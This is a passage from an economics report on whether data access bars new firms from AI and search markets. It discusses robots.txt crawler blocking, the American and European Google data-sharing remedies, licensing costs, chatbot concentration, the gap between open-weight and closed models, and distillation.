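*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) argues that the GDPR also encourages firms to process data themselves and favors those that deal directly with consumers. A firm with millions of users can ask them for permission the next time they log in, while an entrant has no users to ask and finds it harder to buy records from others. In the worked example from Norbäck and Persson's model, a privacy law that cut the entrant's share of the incumbent's data from three quarters to a quarter would reduce the most it would pay to enter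 by at least two thirds, before compliance costs.

The GDPR helps entrants in two ways. It gives people a right to take their data to another firm, much as open banking does. It also limits how incumbents can use the records they hold, which benefits entrants with weak access to data if it makes the incumbents' data less useful. The evidence so far suggests that the law's disadvantages for new firms have mattered more. Venture investment fell most for newer firms. In a German survey that Blind, Niebel and Rammer used to study the law's effect on innovation, larger and older firms gained more sales from improved products than smaller and younger firms.

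### Websites that block AI crawlers

In the model market, many of the newest restrictions come from website owners. A website can publish a file, robots.txt, that asks particular crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) not to visit. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites, and 25.2 percent of the thousand most popular, fully blocked OpenAI's crawler in August and September 2025. Korinek and Vipra cite a much higher figure, 79 percent, for American news sites, whose owners have the most to lose from a chatbot that repeats their work.

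These blocks could hurt large and small developers differently. Many sites name the crawlers of well-known companies, so an unknown crawler may still get in. But *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) found 71 sites that had banned all crawlers, which excludes newcomers as well. Some news outlets block every popular AI crawler except that of a developer with a license. A developer that copied the web before 2023 may also have pages that a newcomer can no longer collect. That would be a barrier to entry even by Stigler's strict definition, unless an archive such as Common Crawl kept those pages.

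The share of sites blocking Google's search crawler stayed about the same from 2023 to 2025. Site owners have a strong reason to admit the crawler because they want to appear in search results. A new search engine or AI developer has less to offer them in return for access.

Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry*, argue that data access does not currently keep firms out of generative AI. They say that developers can get training data free or buy it in a thriving market, and that independent firms compete with technology giants through better algorithms or products that are easier to use. This plausibly explains why many developers have entered the model market, but data is not equally affordable for all of them. A $10 million license adds 1 percent to a training budget of $1 billion and 50 percent to a budget of $20 million.

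The two studies of robots.txt count restrictions but don't measure whether those restrictions made any small developer's model worse or kept any small developer from starting. No one has yet measured the effects of orders that make Google share search data with competitors.

### Whether shared data makes entrants less original

Norbäck and Persson argue against general data sharing because it leads entrants to choose safer, less original projects. None of the studies of open banking, gold exploration or Chinese facial recognition measured how original the entrants' products were. Babina and colleagues came closest by sorting fintechs by type, and found that investment rose by roughly 60 to 90 percent in each of five fields, including lending, payments and compliance software. The entrants were therefore varied, but their products were not necessarily original.

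The average deal in the median country grew from an estimated $4.7 million to about $8.2 million, which is weak evidence that the projects were ambitious. Venture investors look for very high returns, so they probably weren't choosing among unambitious projects. But larger deals may also go to older start-ups that need money to expand.

The best support for Norbäck and Persson's concern comes from research on scientists and laboratory participants. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how accurate data can discourage people from looking further. Suppose five people each choose one of five projects, see everyone's results, and then choose again. Each project has a 50 percent chance of being worth nothing, a 30 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 10. People who choose the same project each get its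 full value.

With no data, the five try different projects and then all move to the best one. Each expects 3.8 in the first round and 8.5 in the second, or 12.3 in total, and two thirds of the time the group finds a project worth 10. If they learn at the start that one project is worth 6, each can choose it twice and get 12. A person who explored alone would expect 3.8 and then 6.8, or 10.6 in total, so nobody explores. Everyone does slightly worse than without the data, and the group never finds a project worth 10.

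When Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a game like this, revealing a project of middling value reduced the group's earnings by 5 percent and its chance of finding the best project by 56 percent. Revealing a poor project had no significant effect, and revealing the best one helped. They found a similar pattern in research on 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where early work had found a moderately promising gene than for those where it had found only poor candidates.

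This differs from the mechanism in Norbäck and Persson's model, where shared data improves the entrant's product and makes a modest project profitable. In the experiment, people stopped exploring because others would share the benefit of what they found. The effect also weakened when those who copied a discovery earned less from it, as competing start-ups usually do. Founders who learned from an incumbent's ledgers that sorting receipts is a decent business might all build receipt scanners, but they would split the customers.

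Other studies have found the opposite. *Digitizing Knowledge, Democratizing Innovation* (Kwon, Deng and Park, 2025) examined American life science start-ups from 2003 to 2010. Google made patent records searchable online in December 2006. Until then, inventors often had to visit an archive to read them. After the change, start-ups filed more and better patent applications, and their inventions became more novel. The effects were largest for start-ups far from an archive. The novelty of the knowledge they drew on rose by about a third for each additional 100 miles of distance. Large established companies showed no such change.

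In 1995, a new policy reduced the price of Landsat satellite images and the restrictions on sharing them. A more diverse group of authors then published on a wider range of places, according to a study of about 24,000 papers that used the images. Nagaraj conducted the study with Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan and presented it in *Private Use of Public Information*.

The difference may come from how much of the field the data covers. Patent records and satellite images show thousands of possibilities, including gaps that nobody has explored. The data in the laboratory game showed one acceptable choice. An incumbent's operational data is probably between the two. The founders would learn a great deal from the ledgers about what shops already do with their books, but little about products that no shop has used.

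Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation*, found that German firms shifted from entirely new products to improvements in existing ones under the GDPR. They attribute this to the cost of compliance, which left fewer resources for new products. If limited access to data made firms bolder, we might expect the law to have produced more radical innovation instead. But this is weak evidence against the model, because the survey covers firms in general, not just new ones, and the law affected incumbents' data as well as entrants' access to it.

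Norbäck and Persson could be right about the average entrant even if sharing data increased the number of original products. Suppose 20 of every 100 fintech entrants have an original product. If open banking raised the number of entrants by 36 percent, the same percentage by which it raised the number of deals, there would be 136 entrants. The number of original products would then fall only if fewer than 14.7 percent of entrants had one.

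## Company records, court findings and competition inquiries

Most studies of new firms recorded how exposed an industry was to AI, but not which companies held its data. Lawsuits and regulation are better sources on whether useful data is concentrated in a few firms, because the companies involved have to open their records or justify their conduct. The evidence of concentration is strong for web search and much weaker for the models behind chatbots.

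### Google's search records

The American government sued Google in 2020. Its complaint, which Abbott and Marar quote, cites a former Google chief executive who was asked to name the company's biggest strength in search. He answered that "scale is the key", meaning the amount of data Google could use.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had maintained illegal monopolies in general search and in text ads on search pages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. He found that Google had abused its position by paying device makers such as Apple to make it the default search engine (Fortune, 2025). Being the default brought Google more searches, and with them more data on what people click. When Mehta chose remedies in September 2025, he counted this scale among the "fruits" of the violation, according to a Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary.

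The ruling weakens one objection to treating data as a barrier to entry, because paying to be the default search engine doesn't improve the product. Manne and Auer, whom Abbott and Marar quote, argue that if data is a barrier because it improves the incumbent's product, then any improvement is a barrier, and so is competition itself. That is a good argument about a firm that collected its data by winning customers, as Google did at first. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks the courts have been far too lenient with Google but agrees that it captured the market with a superior tool. How many searches Google would have won without the payments is less clear, since few Google users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment left when asked to choose a search engine.

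The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts Google's share of search in Europe above 90 percent "for decades" and concludes that no other search engine can match it. Abbott and Marar, who oppose new rules on data, also write that Google has a monopoly over search indexing (the cataloging of web pages) and user data. Hardly anyone disputes the concentration in search, but there is disagreement about whether the same is true of generative AI.

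### The American remedies

Mehta ordered Google to share data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results and ads (syndication). Particle.news' *Google Seeks Stay of Court-Ordered Search Data Sharing* lists some of the data, including each page's spam score, signals of its quality and popularity, and when Google first and last crawled it. Google does not have to share advertising data. A technical committee will help carry out the order and set privacy protections. For six years, Google also may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant or Gemini chatbot app.

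The government filed the case two years before ChatGPT appeared, but the order covers AI companies too. According to *Google Must Share Data With AI Rivals*, Mehta reasoned that competitors such as OpenAI had weakened Google's dominance in search in a way that Bing and DuckDuckGo had not. This was also a reason for restraint, and the order lets Google keep Chrome and its Android phone software and continue paying Apple and Mozilla to feature its search engine.

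Both sides have appealed. In January 2026 Google asked Judge Mehta to suspend only the data sharing and syndication, arguing that it could never recover disclosed trade secrets, even if it won its appeal (The Star, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). Mehta refused in May because the sharing was "still months away" and nobody could yet point to a concrete harm, but he left Google free to ask again (order quoted in MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google has since told him that the government's plans for carrying out the order go further than the order itself (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

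In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case want a ban on payments for default placement, arguing that Google can otherwise use the proceeds of its past conduct to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October Google asked the same court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

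In Allcott and colleagues' simulation, temporarily changing the default search engine led many users to switch, while sharing data led none to. This supports the states' emphasis on defaults. However, the simulation covered only Bing and desktop computers, and an AI company might do more with the data than Bing would.

Abbott and Marar argue that existing antitrust law can deal with a firm that abuses its control of data, so governments don't need new rules in advance. The Google case partly supports this, since the court found a violation and ordered Google to share data. But the case is now six years old and both sides are still appealing. McAfee and Mialon count harm from delay in their definition of an antitrust barrier, so by that definition a search engine that needed the data in 2020 has already faced a serious barrier.

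### The European order

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. One rule requires them to offer competing search engines, on fair terms, anonymized data on searches, rankings, views and clicks. Google had to comply from March 2024 and offered a dataset the day before the deadline.

Almost nobody wanted the search data Google released. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the data came out every three months, was 4.5 months old on average when it arrived, and gave no location more precise than the country. To protect privacy, Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Commission found that this and Google's other filters removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique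 queries.

Competitors most needed data on rare searches because, as Klein and colleagues found, small search engines lag behind Google mainly on rare terms. A competitor could have learned from Google's dataset what people click after searching for the weather in Berlin, but it could soon learn that from its own users. The dataset would have included nothing about a search that 29 people had made.

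On July 16, 2026, the Commission adopted a binding order that replaces this method. Google must remove names, account details and exact times, so that nobody can easily tell which searches came from the same person. It must also drop searches that are very long or contain rare terms such as full names, street addresses or passwords. Each remaining search must come from a group of at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language. Those users no longer need to have typed the same words, so a search for "dishwasher smells after cleaning filter" would probably be kept even if only three people had made it.

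The data must also be much fresher. Google can delay it by up to seven days, but normally by no longer than its own systems take to receive it. Each recipient can use it for up to five years.

AI chatbots that offer search qualify, though Google had resisted including them. An applicant must have at least 50,000 average monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have more than €50 million in capital. An independent auditor must approve the applicant's safeguards before it receives anything, and again every year.

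These conditions protect privacy, but they exclude the newest entrants. An 18-month-old search company with 60,000 users and €20 million in funding must wait another six months for access, even though it may need the data more than any other applicant.

The order lets recipients use the data to improve their search technology, including the part of a chatbot that looks things up on the web, but not to train general-purpose AI models, for advertising or to systematically copy Google's results. It therefore addresses concentration in search but has little effect on the market for AI models.

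Google can charge only what it costs to provide the data, plus a limited return on the capital involved. The price includes a share of one-off costs, such as preparing the dataset, which Google divides among the firms enrolled when the program opens. If those costs were €6 million, three firms would pay €2 million each and twelve would pay €500,000 each. Low uptake could therefore price out small firms. DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused competitor, complains that outside auditors will check the recipients but nobody checks the costs Google reports (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

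On September 29, 2026, Google appealed to the EU's General Court against the European Commission's order to share search data, saying the order makes it share people's private searches without enough anonymization (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It has asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*). Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, also argues that most recipients of the data would not be European.

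The privacy concern has some support. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, wrote to the Commission in May. Talus welcomed the Commission's effort but warned that the method might not be sufficient in other cases and asked the Commission to monitor it closely. The searches will still contain information about other people. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the order protects the searcher, and the GDPR makes each recipient responsible for the data about Mbappé. That responsibility is again easier for a large firm to manage.

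| | American judgment, September 2025 | European order, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get data | Qualified competitors, including AI companies | Search engines and chatbots with search that meet the size, age or funding, and audit conditions |
| What Google provides | Index and ranking data, and syndicated search results and ads | Searches, the links shown, their positions and what users did with them |
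| What Google keeps | Advertising data | Its algorithms, user accounts, search histories and links in ads |
| Position in early December 2026 | Both sides have appealed, and Mehta has so far refused to pause the sharing | Sharing is due to start in January 2027, and Google has appealed and asked for a suspension |

A second order, adopted the same day, requires Google to let people on Android phones start a competing AI assistant by voice and have it act in other apps, for instance to book a taxi, by July 2027 (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)). About 60 percent of EU users have an Android phone, where Google's own assistant can do things that others can't. Access to these users may matter as much as the search data, because an assistant collects its own usage data once people can use it.

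Earlier European measures had little effect on search. PPC Land reports that a University of Antwerp analysis published in July 2026 found that the Digital Markets Act had moved about six million users to the Firefox browser, while Google kept about 90 percent of the search market. This may be because Google pays Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to feature its search engine.

### Buying and collecting training data

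A developer of foundation models needs text and images more than search clicks, and much of what it needs is free or for sale. Abbott and Marar list large open collections, including Common Crawl's 50 billion web pages and a set of 5.85 billion captioned images. Developers license other material, mostly at undisclosed prices. As an exception, *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch 2026) reports that the discussion site Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI for a steady supply of new posts.

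Abbott and Marar argue that independent developers can afford data, citing the money those developers had raised by March 2024. Comparing those amounts with Reddit's price gives a more mixed picture.

| Developer | Raised by March 2024 | One $60 million license | Ten such licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5 billion | 1% | 12% |
| Aleph Alpha | $641 million | 9% | 94% |
| Mistral AI | $553 million | 11% | 108% |
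| Cohere | $435 million | 14% | 138% |
| AI21 Labs | $321 million | 19% | 187% |

Several of these firms have probably raised much more since, and a smaller developer might negotiate a lower price. But the best-funded entrant could easily buy data on this scale, while the others would have had to choose carefully what to buy. Secret prices make that choice harder because neither buyers nor publishers can compare offers.

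A license can also shut out other companies. After its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other companies' crawlers, and for a time Google was the only search engine that could show new Reddit posts. But Radsch finds that truly exclusive licenses are extremely rare, and accepts that licensed data is unlikely to decide which firms win while that remains true. She worries more about conditions with a similar effect, such as tying a license to one company's cloud services.

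Collecting web pages directly is getting harder for newcomers. Cloudflare, which carries about 20 percent of web traffic, has begun to block AI crawlers by default. Google's search crawler has largely escaped such blocks. It can also feed Google's AI products, partly because, according to Radsch, publishers can't keep their work out of AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results, without risking their place in the results themselves. By late 2025 these answers appeared in about 60 percent of searches. Google can therefore use pages in its AI products that publishers might refuse to a new developer.

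Copyright adds a cost that is hard to measure. Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers who are sued over what their AI tools produce. Small developers usually can't afford such a promise. A cautious company choosing between two equally good models would have a reason to pick the larger firm's, and that firm would then also collect the customer's usage data.

### Two readings of the same facts

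Radsch argues that large firms' power comes from combining different kinds of data, so looking at one dataset at a time misses it. A firm can collect data from its own users, license it, take it from the open web or generate it synthetically, and each kind makes the others more useful. Microsoft, for example, trained AI systems on content from LinkedIn, Bing and the code-sharing site GitHub, and its coding assistant now brings more developers to its cloud services.

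In Radsch's view, a firm's power comes less from the data it already has than from deciding who can collect data in future and on what terms. In bookkeeping, the incumbent's control over its customers' future records would therefore matter more than its ten years of ledgers. If it stopped shops from exporting their books or connecting other software to its own, the founders could not start collecting usage data.

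Radsch criticizes the American remedies for treating search as a separate market and leaving Google's AI business alone. Her criticism is partly unfair, since the American order lets AI companies receive data and bans exclusive contracts for the Gemini app. But neither the American judgment nor the European order prevents Google from using its own search records to improve its AI products, the reuse that concerns her most.

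Abbott and Marar would call a cost a barrier only if it reduces consumer welfare compared with what would happen if the government intervened. They point out that Google overtook Yahoo, and TikTok gained ground on Instagram, despite starting with far fewer users and less data. Having the right data also matters more than having a lot of it. For example, a facial recognition system for a diverse city will learn more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one sex or race. They also expect open datasets and synthetic data to fill many of the gaps.

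Their argument about the right data can support either side. The founders don't need a million random documents, but the data they do need is the incumbent's collection of sorted payments. Radsch replies that the quality of synthetic data depends on the model that produces it, and so on the real data used to train that model.

Competition authorities have mostly taken Radsch's side, though more often in warnings than in findings. The FTC warned in 2023, and again in a 2025 staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, that control of data could strengthen large firms. Its 2023 merger guidelines with the Justice Department say that a platform could buy data to keep it from competitors. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported on foundation models in 2023 and 2024, and France's competition authority took evidence in 2024. The British authority noted that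 adapting a model to one field needs smaller, more carefully chosen datasets than training it from scratch, a point Abbott and Marar cite in their own argument. Schwartz reports that the British authority required Google, starting in June 2026, to let users pass their search data to authorized firms, such as those offering personal discounts. None of this amounts to a finding that a lack of data kept a particular AI developer out of the market.

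### Who leads in chatbots

Google trails OpenAI in chatbot use, which suggests that search data does not give a decisive advantage in generative AI. Abbott and Marar quote shares for December 2025, calculated by a marketing firm, that give ChatGPT 61.3 percent of chatbot use, Google's Gemini 14.6 percent and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6 percent. OpenAI began without a search engine or a social network, and Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot have also built strong models without a search engine.

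This is good evidence that having the most older data doesn't guarantee success in a new market, as the founder of x.ai argued about Google's emails. But the same figures show a concentrated market. The squares of these three shares, a standard measure of concentration, add up to more than 4,100. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Concentration is even higher in the model market. Abbott and Marar combine ChatGPT and Copilot because both run on OpenAI's models, for a total share of 73.9 percent. Three months earlier, the total was 74.7 percent and Gemini had 13.4 percent. The small shift was toward Google, the data-rich firm, but three months is too short to call it a trend.

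Abbott and Marar also point out that smaller chatbots were growing faster. In January 2025, one estimate had Claude's users growing by 15 percent a quarter and ChatGPT's by 8 percent. If those rates held, a competitor with a fifteenth of ChatGPT's users, growing at Claude's rate, would need almost eleven years to catch up, and ChatGPT would collect far more conversations in the meantime. OpenAI may have entered with little data and now have a great deal of it, in which case its success would be a poor guide to the next entrant's chances.

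Abbott and Marar's example of xAI is also weaker than it looks. They say the company trained its Grok model entirely on public web data, but a source they cite also mentions posts on X, the social network with the same owner. Radsch reports that X shared its users' data with xAI and restricted access for others. An outside developer could read many of those posts but couldn't easily collect them all.

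### Computing power and money

The companies that succeeded without much data had a lot of money. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI. Amazon put billions into Anthropic and gave it access to its chips and cloud services. Reddit's $60 million license is less than half a percent of Microsoft's investment. Meta planned to own $10 billion of Nvidia chips, the price of more than 160 such licenses. For the most capable models, computing power therefore looks like a much larger expense than licensed data.

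The comparison leaves out data that nobody sells. Google doesn't sell its full click records, and YouTube's terms forbid other developers to train on its videos. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google can use both sources. If a future model needed such data, an entrant with $14 billion still couldn't buy it. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that text and code models haven't needed it so far, but it is weaker evidence about video models.

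The effects of money and data are also hard to separate, because money can buy data. Search provides more than half of the revenue of Google's parent company, and some of that revenue comes from a monopoly that the court found illegal. Google can spend this revenue on chips as well as data. If Google shared its click records, competitors still would not have an equal income.

The largest independent developers got their money and computing power from companies that already had plenty of data. Abbott and Marar see these partnerships as a way for start-ups to reach big platforms' resources and customers, while Radsch sees them as a way for the platforms to extend their power, since Microsoft was for a time OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Both descriptions fit the facts. A start-up with an excellent idea and little data could enter the model market, but usually only with backing from a firm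 it would also have to compete with.

Application firms face different barriers. The bookkeeping founders can rent a model for a small monthly bill, so they don't need $14 billion or a license from Reddit. They lack the incumbent's private ledgers, however, and none of the judgments, orders or inquiries described here covers such records.

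## Usage and performance data on open models

Claim (d), that open-source machine learning makes up for an entrant's lack of data, assumes that open models are good enough to build products on and that firms use them. Researchers have measured both, but their figures depend heavily on the test or platform used. They know much less about whether open models lead people to start firms.

### How far behind the best open models are

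Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how long ago the best closed model was only as good as the best open one is now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. These figures come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, on which Kimi scored 337, Ergo 323 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 368.

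To see how the lag is calculated, suppose closed models set records of 300 on January 1, 340 on April 1 and 360 on June 1. An open model that scores 339 on July 1 is 91 days behind, because the record passed 339 on April 1. If it scored 341, it would be only 30 days behind, so a two-point difference on the index would change the lag by two months. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4, and reached 93 only because 29 days passed. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, so there is no clear trend.

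Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculates how far open models lag behind closed ones on each day and averages the results to reduce the effect of release dates. The average lag was four months from January to May 2026, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. To allow for measurement error, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

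The margins of error are large. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, which is within that range.

The lag also varies with the kind of ability. In October 2026 the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with 160 points. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). By October the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten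 for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

### Why the gap may be larger than it looks

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune their models to public tests because they can read the questions. Epoch AI suggests that open developers do this more aggressively, and that its own estimate of the gap is therefore too small. Closed developers also do not release some of their best models, so the gap between the best existing models and those anyone can download is wider still.

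A fixed set of tests can also hide a gap between models as they improve, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly look equal even if harder questions would separate them. SemiAnalysis therefore compared models on tests suited to each period, giving the best result of the period a score of 100. Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, just below GPT-4o's 95.5.

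Open models look weaker on practical work than on most indexes. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as building data tools and writing short research articles, and none reliably met its standards. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) expresses open models' lag behind closed ones in terms of the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, completes half of the tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models trail by about 4.4 months, so at any given time closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. An open model released at the same time as Opus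 4.6 would therefore handle tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla also finds that the task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. Open models would catch up in less than a year if both trends continued, but this forecast is weak because Epoch AI's measure of the gap grew from three months to four between 2025 and 2026.

The bookkeeping founders can use a model to sort payments and to write their software. Sorting a payment takes a person a few seconds, and open models have probably been able to do it for some time. Writing the software is a longer task, and a closed model may still be worth its price for that. The founders could write the software with a closed model and have it sort payments with an open one.

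### Downloads, use and revenue

Developers can publish modified versions of other developers' models on Hugging Face. In its summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, the platform counted 151,448 such derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, a rate that would bring the total to about 175,000 by the end of November. The platform's next report gave a total of more than 170,000, according to ifeng, a Chinese news site, in *Hugging Face Report* (2026). Alibaba claims over 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), but does not say how it counts them.

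Counts of derivatives and downloads are both hard to interpret. A derivative may be a serious product, a student's exercise or the same model compressed to fit a smaller computer. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies, is the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google. Alibaba's models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, but a company's automated tests may download the same file hundreds of times, and a firm that serves a million customers with a model may download it only once.

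About 86 percent of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads since they appeared, and 1.5 percent account for 99.2 percent of all downloads, according to figures from the summer report given in Wallstreetcn's *American open models copy China's homework*. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls their adoption "brutally concentrated", because many more developers publish open models than sell closed ones.

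Counting requests comes closer to measuring use. Long reports in *Chinese open-source models overtake America's in downloads* (Wallstreetcn) that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform that hosts web applications. This figure covers only one company's customers, mostly software developers, and leaves out people who chat with ChatGPT directly. It also counts a request for one word the same as a request for a whole program.

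According to Mozilla's report, open models do about a third of AI work but receive only about 4 percent of the money. If both figures cover the same market, a unit of work on an open model costs about a twelfth of what it costs on a closed one. List prices can differ by about as much. ifeng compares GLM-5.2, an open model priced at $4.40 per million output tokens (pieces of words), with Claude Fable 5, priced at $50. GLM-5.2 won a web design contest.

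Revenue share is a poor measure of how much entrants gain from open models, because a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays the developer nothing. Entrants would choose an open model because it is cheap, so a low revenue share can be a sign of success. It is a worse sign for developers, who have to fund their next model.

The price difference is also smaller among the strongest models. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58.

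### Why firms pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release, soon closed most of the remaining gap, and cost 87 percent less to run. Yet customers sent them only about a fifth of their work. At that price difference and share of use, open models would earn about 3 percent of revenue, close to Mozilla's estimate. Nagle and Yue calculate that customers would save about $25 billion a year by moving work to open models whenever they were better and cheaper.

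Switching costs, loyalty to known brands and lack of information may keep customers from changing models. OpenRouter's customers can change models with little effort, so switching costs should be lower there than elsewhere.

Another explanation is that the closed models are better in ways that public tests miss. Secret tests and Epoch AI's own work support this, and it would make the true saving smaller than $25 billion. Small differences in accuracy can cancel a large difference in price. Suppose the founders have 500 shops with 2,000 payments a year each, and the model writes 500 tokens to sort each payment. At the prices above, the closed model costs $25,000 a year and the open one $2,200, a saving of about $46 per shop. If the closed model sorts 99.5 percent of payments correctly and the open one 99 percent, each shop has ten more mistakes to fix a year with the open model. At $5 of the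 owner's time per mistake, those mistakes cost $50, which is more than the saving.

If the open model is accurate enough, the incumbent can also switch to it and save the same $46 per shop. In Norbäck and Persson's model, an open model would help the entrant, as public data does, but leave the incumbent's lead in data unchanged.

### Open datasets

Most open-weight developers do not publish their training data. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI is an exception, publishing the parameters, training code and data for its OLMo models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that did the same for a national model trained on public supercomputers.

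Other projects publish only data. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens of web text filtered from Common Crawl. Small test models that Hugging Face trained on FineWeb scored higher than those it trained on other public collections. A newcomer can therefore start with cleaned text instead of spending months filtering raw web pages. But Hugging Face did not ask the websites for permission, so a user takes on some of the same copyright risk as a developer who copies the web.

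The Common Pile (2025) avoids that risk by using only public-domain and openly licensed text, about 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents and open-source code. Its creators, led by the nonprofit EleutherAI, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which Meta trained with a similar amount of computing power on unlicensed text. Meta released those models in 2023, so by this comparison models trained on openly licensed data were about two years behind.

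OLMo, which is trained on less restricted data, has come closer to the performance of closed models. In March 2025 the institute reported that its largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. GPT-4o mini was the small, cheap model OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so OLMo 2 had not caught up with the best closed models of the time.

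These comparisons don't show how much of the gap comes from data, because the institute also has far less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold each year since 2022, which makes it harder for a fixed public collection to keep up.

Open data helps the bookkeeping founders less than it helps a new model developer. They might find a few thousand public invoices in it, but not the category a bookkeeper finally chose for each.

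### Learning from another model's answers

An entrant can also get data from a better model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's developer allows access to its probabilities, the student can learn more from each example than it would from a ledger entry. For a payment to a café, a ledger records only the final category, "meals", while a teacher might assign 70 percent to meals, 25 percent to client entertainment and 5 percent to travel. The student then also learns which wrong categories are more plausible. Closed models usually provide only text, so a developer sends them many questions and trains the student on the written answers.

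Distillation can be very cheap. In 2023 a Stanford group bought 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to turn Meta's smallest Llama model into a chatbot called Alpaca. At the $50 price above, 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $1,250 today. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones based on Qwen and Llama, and R1's license lets anyone do the same.

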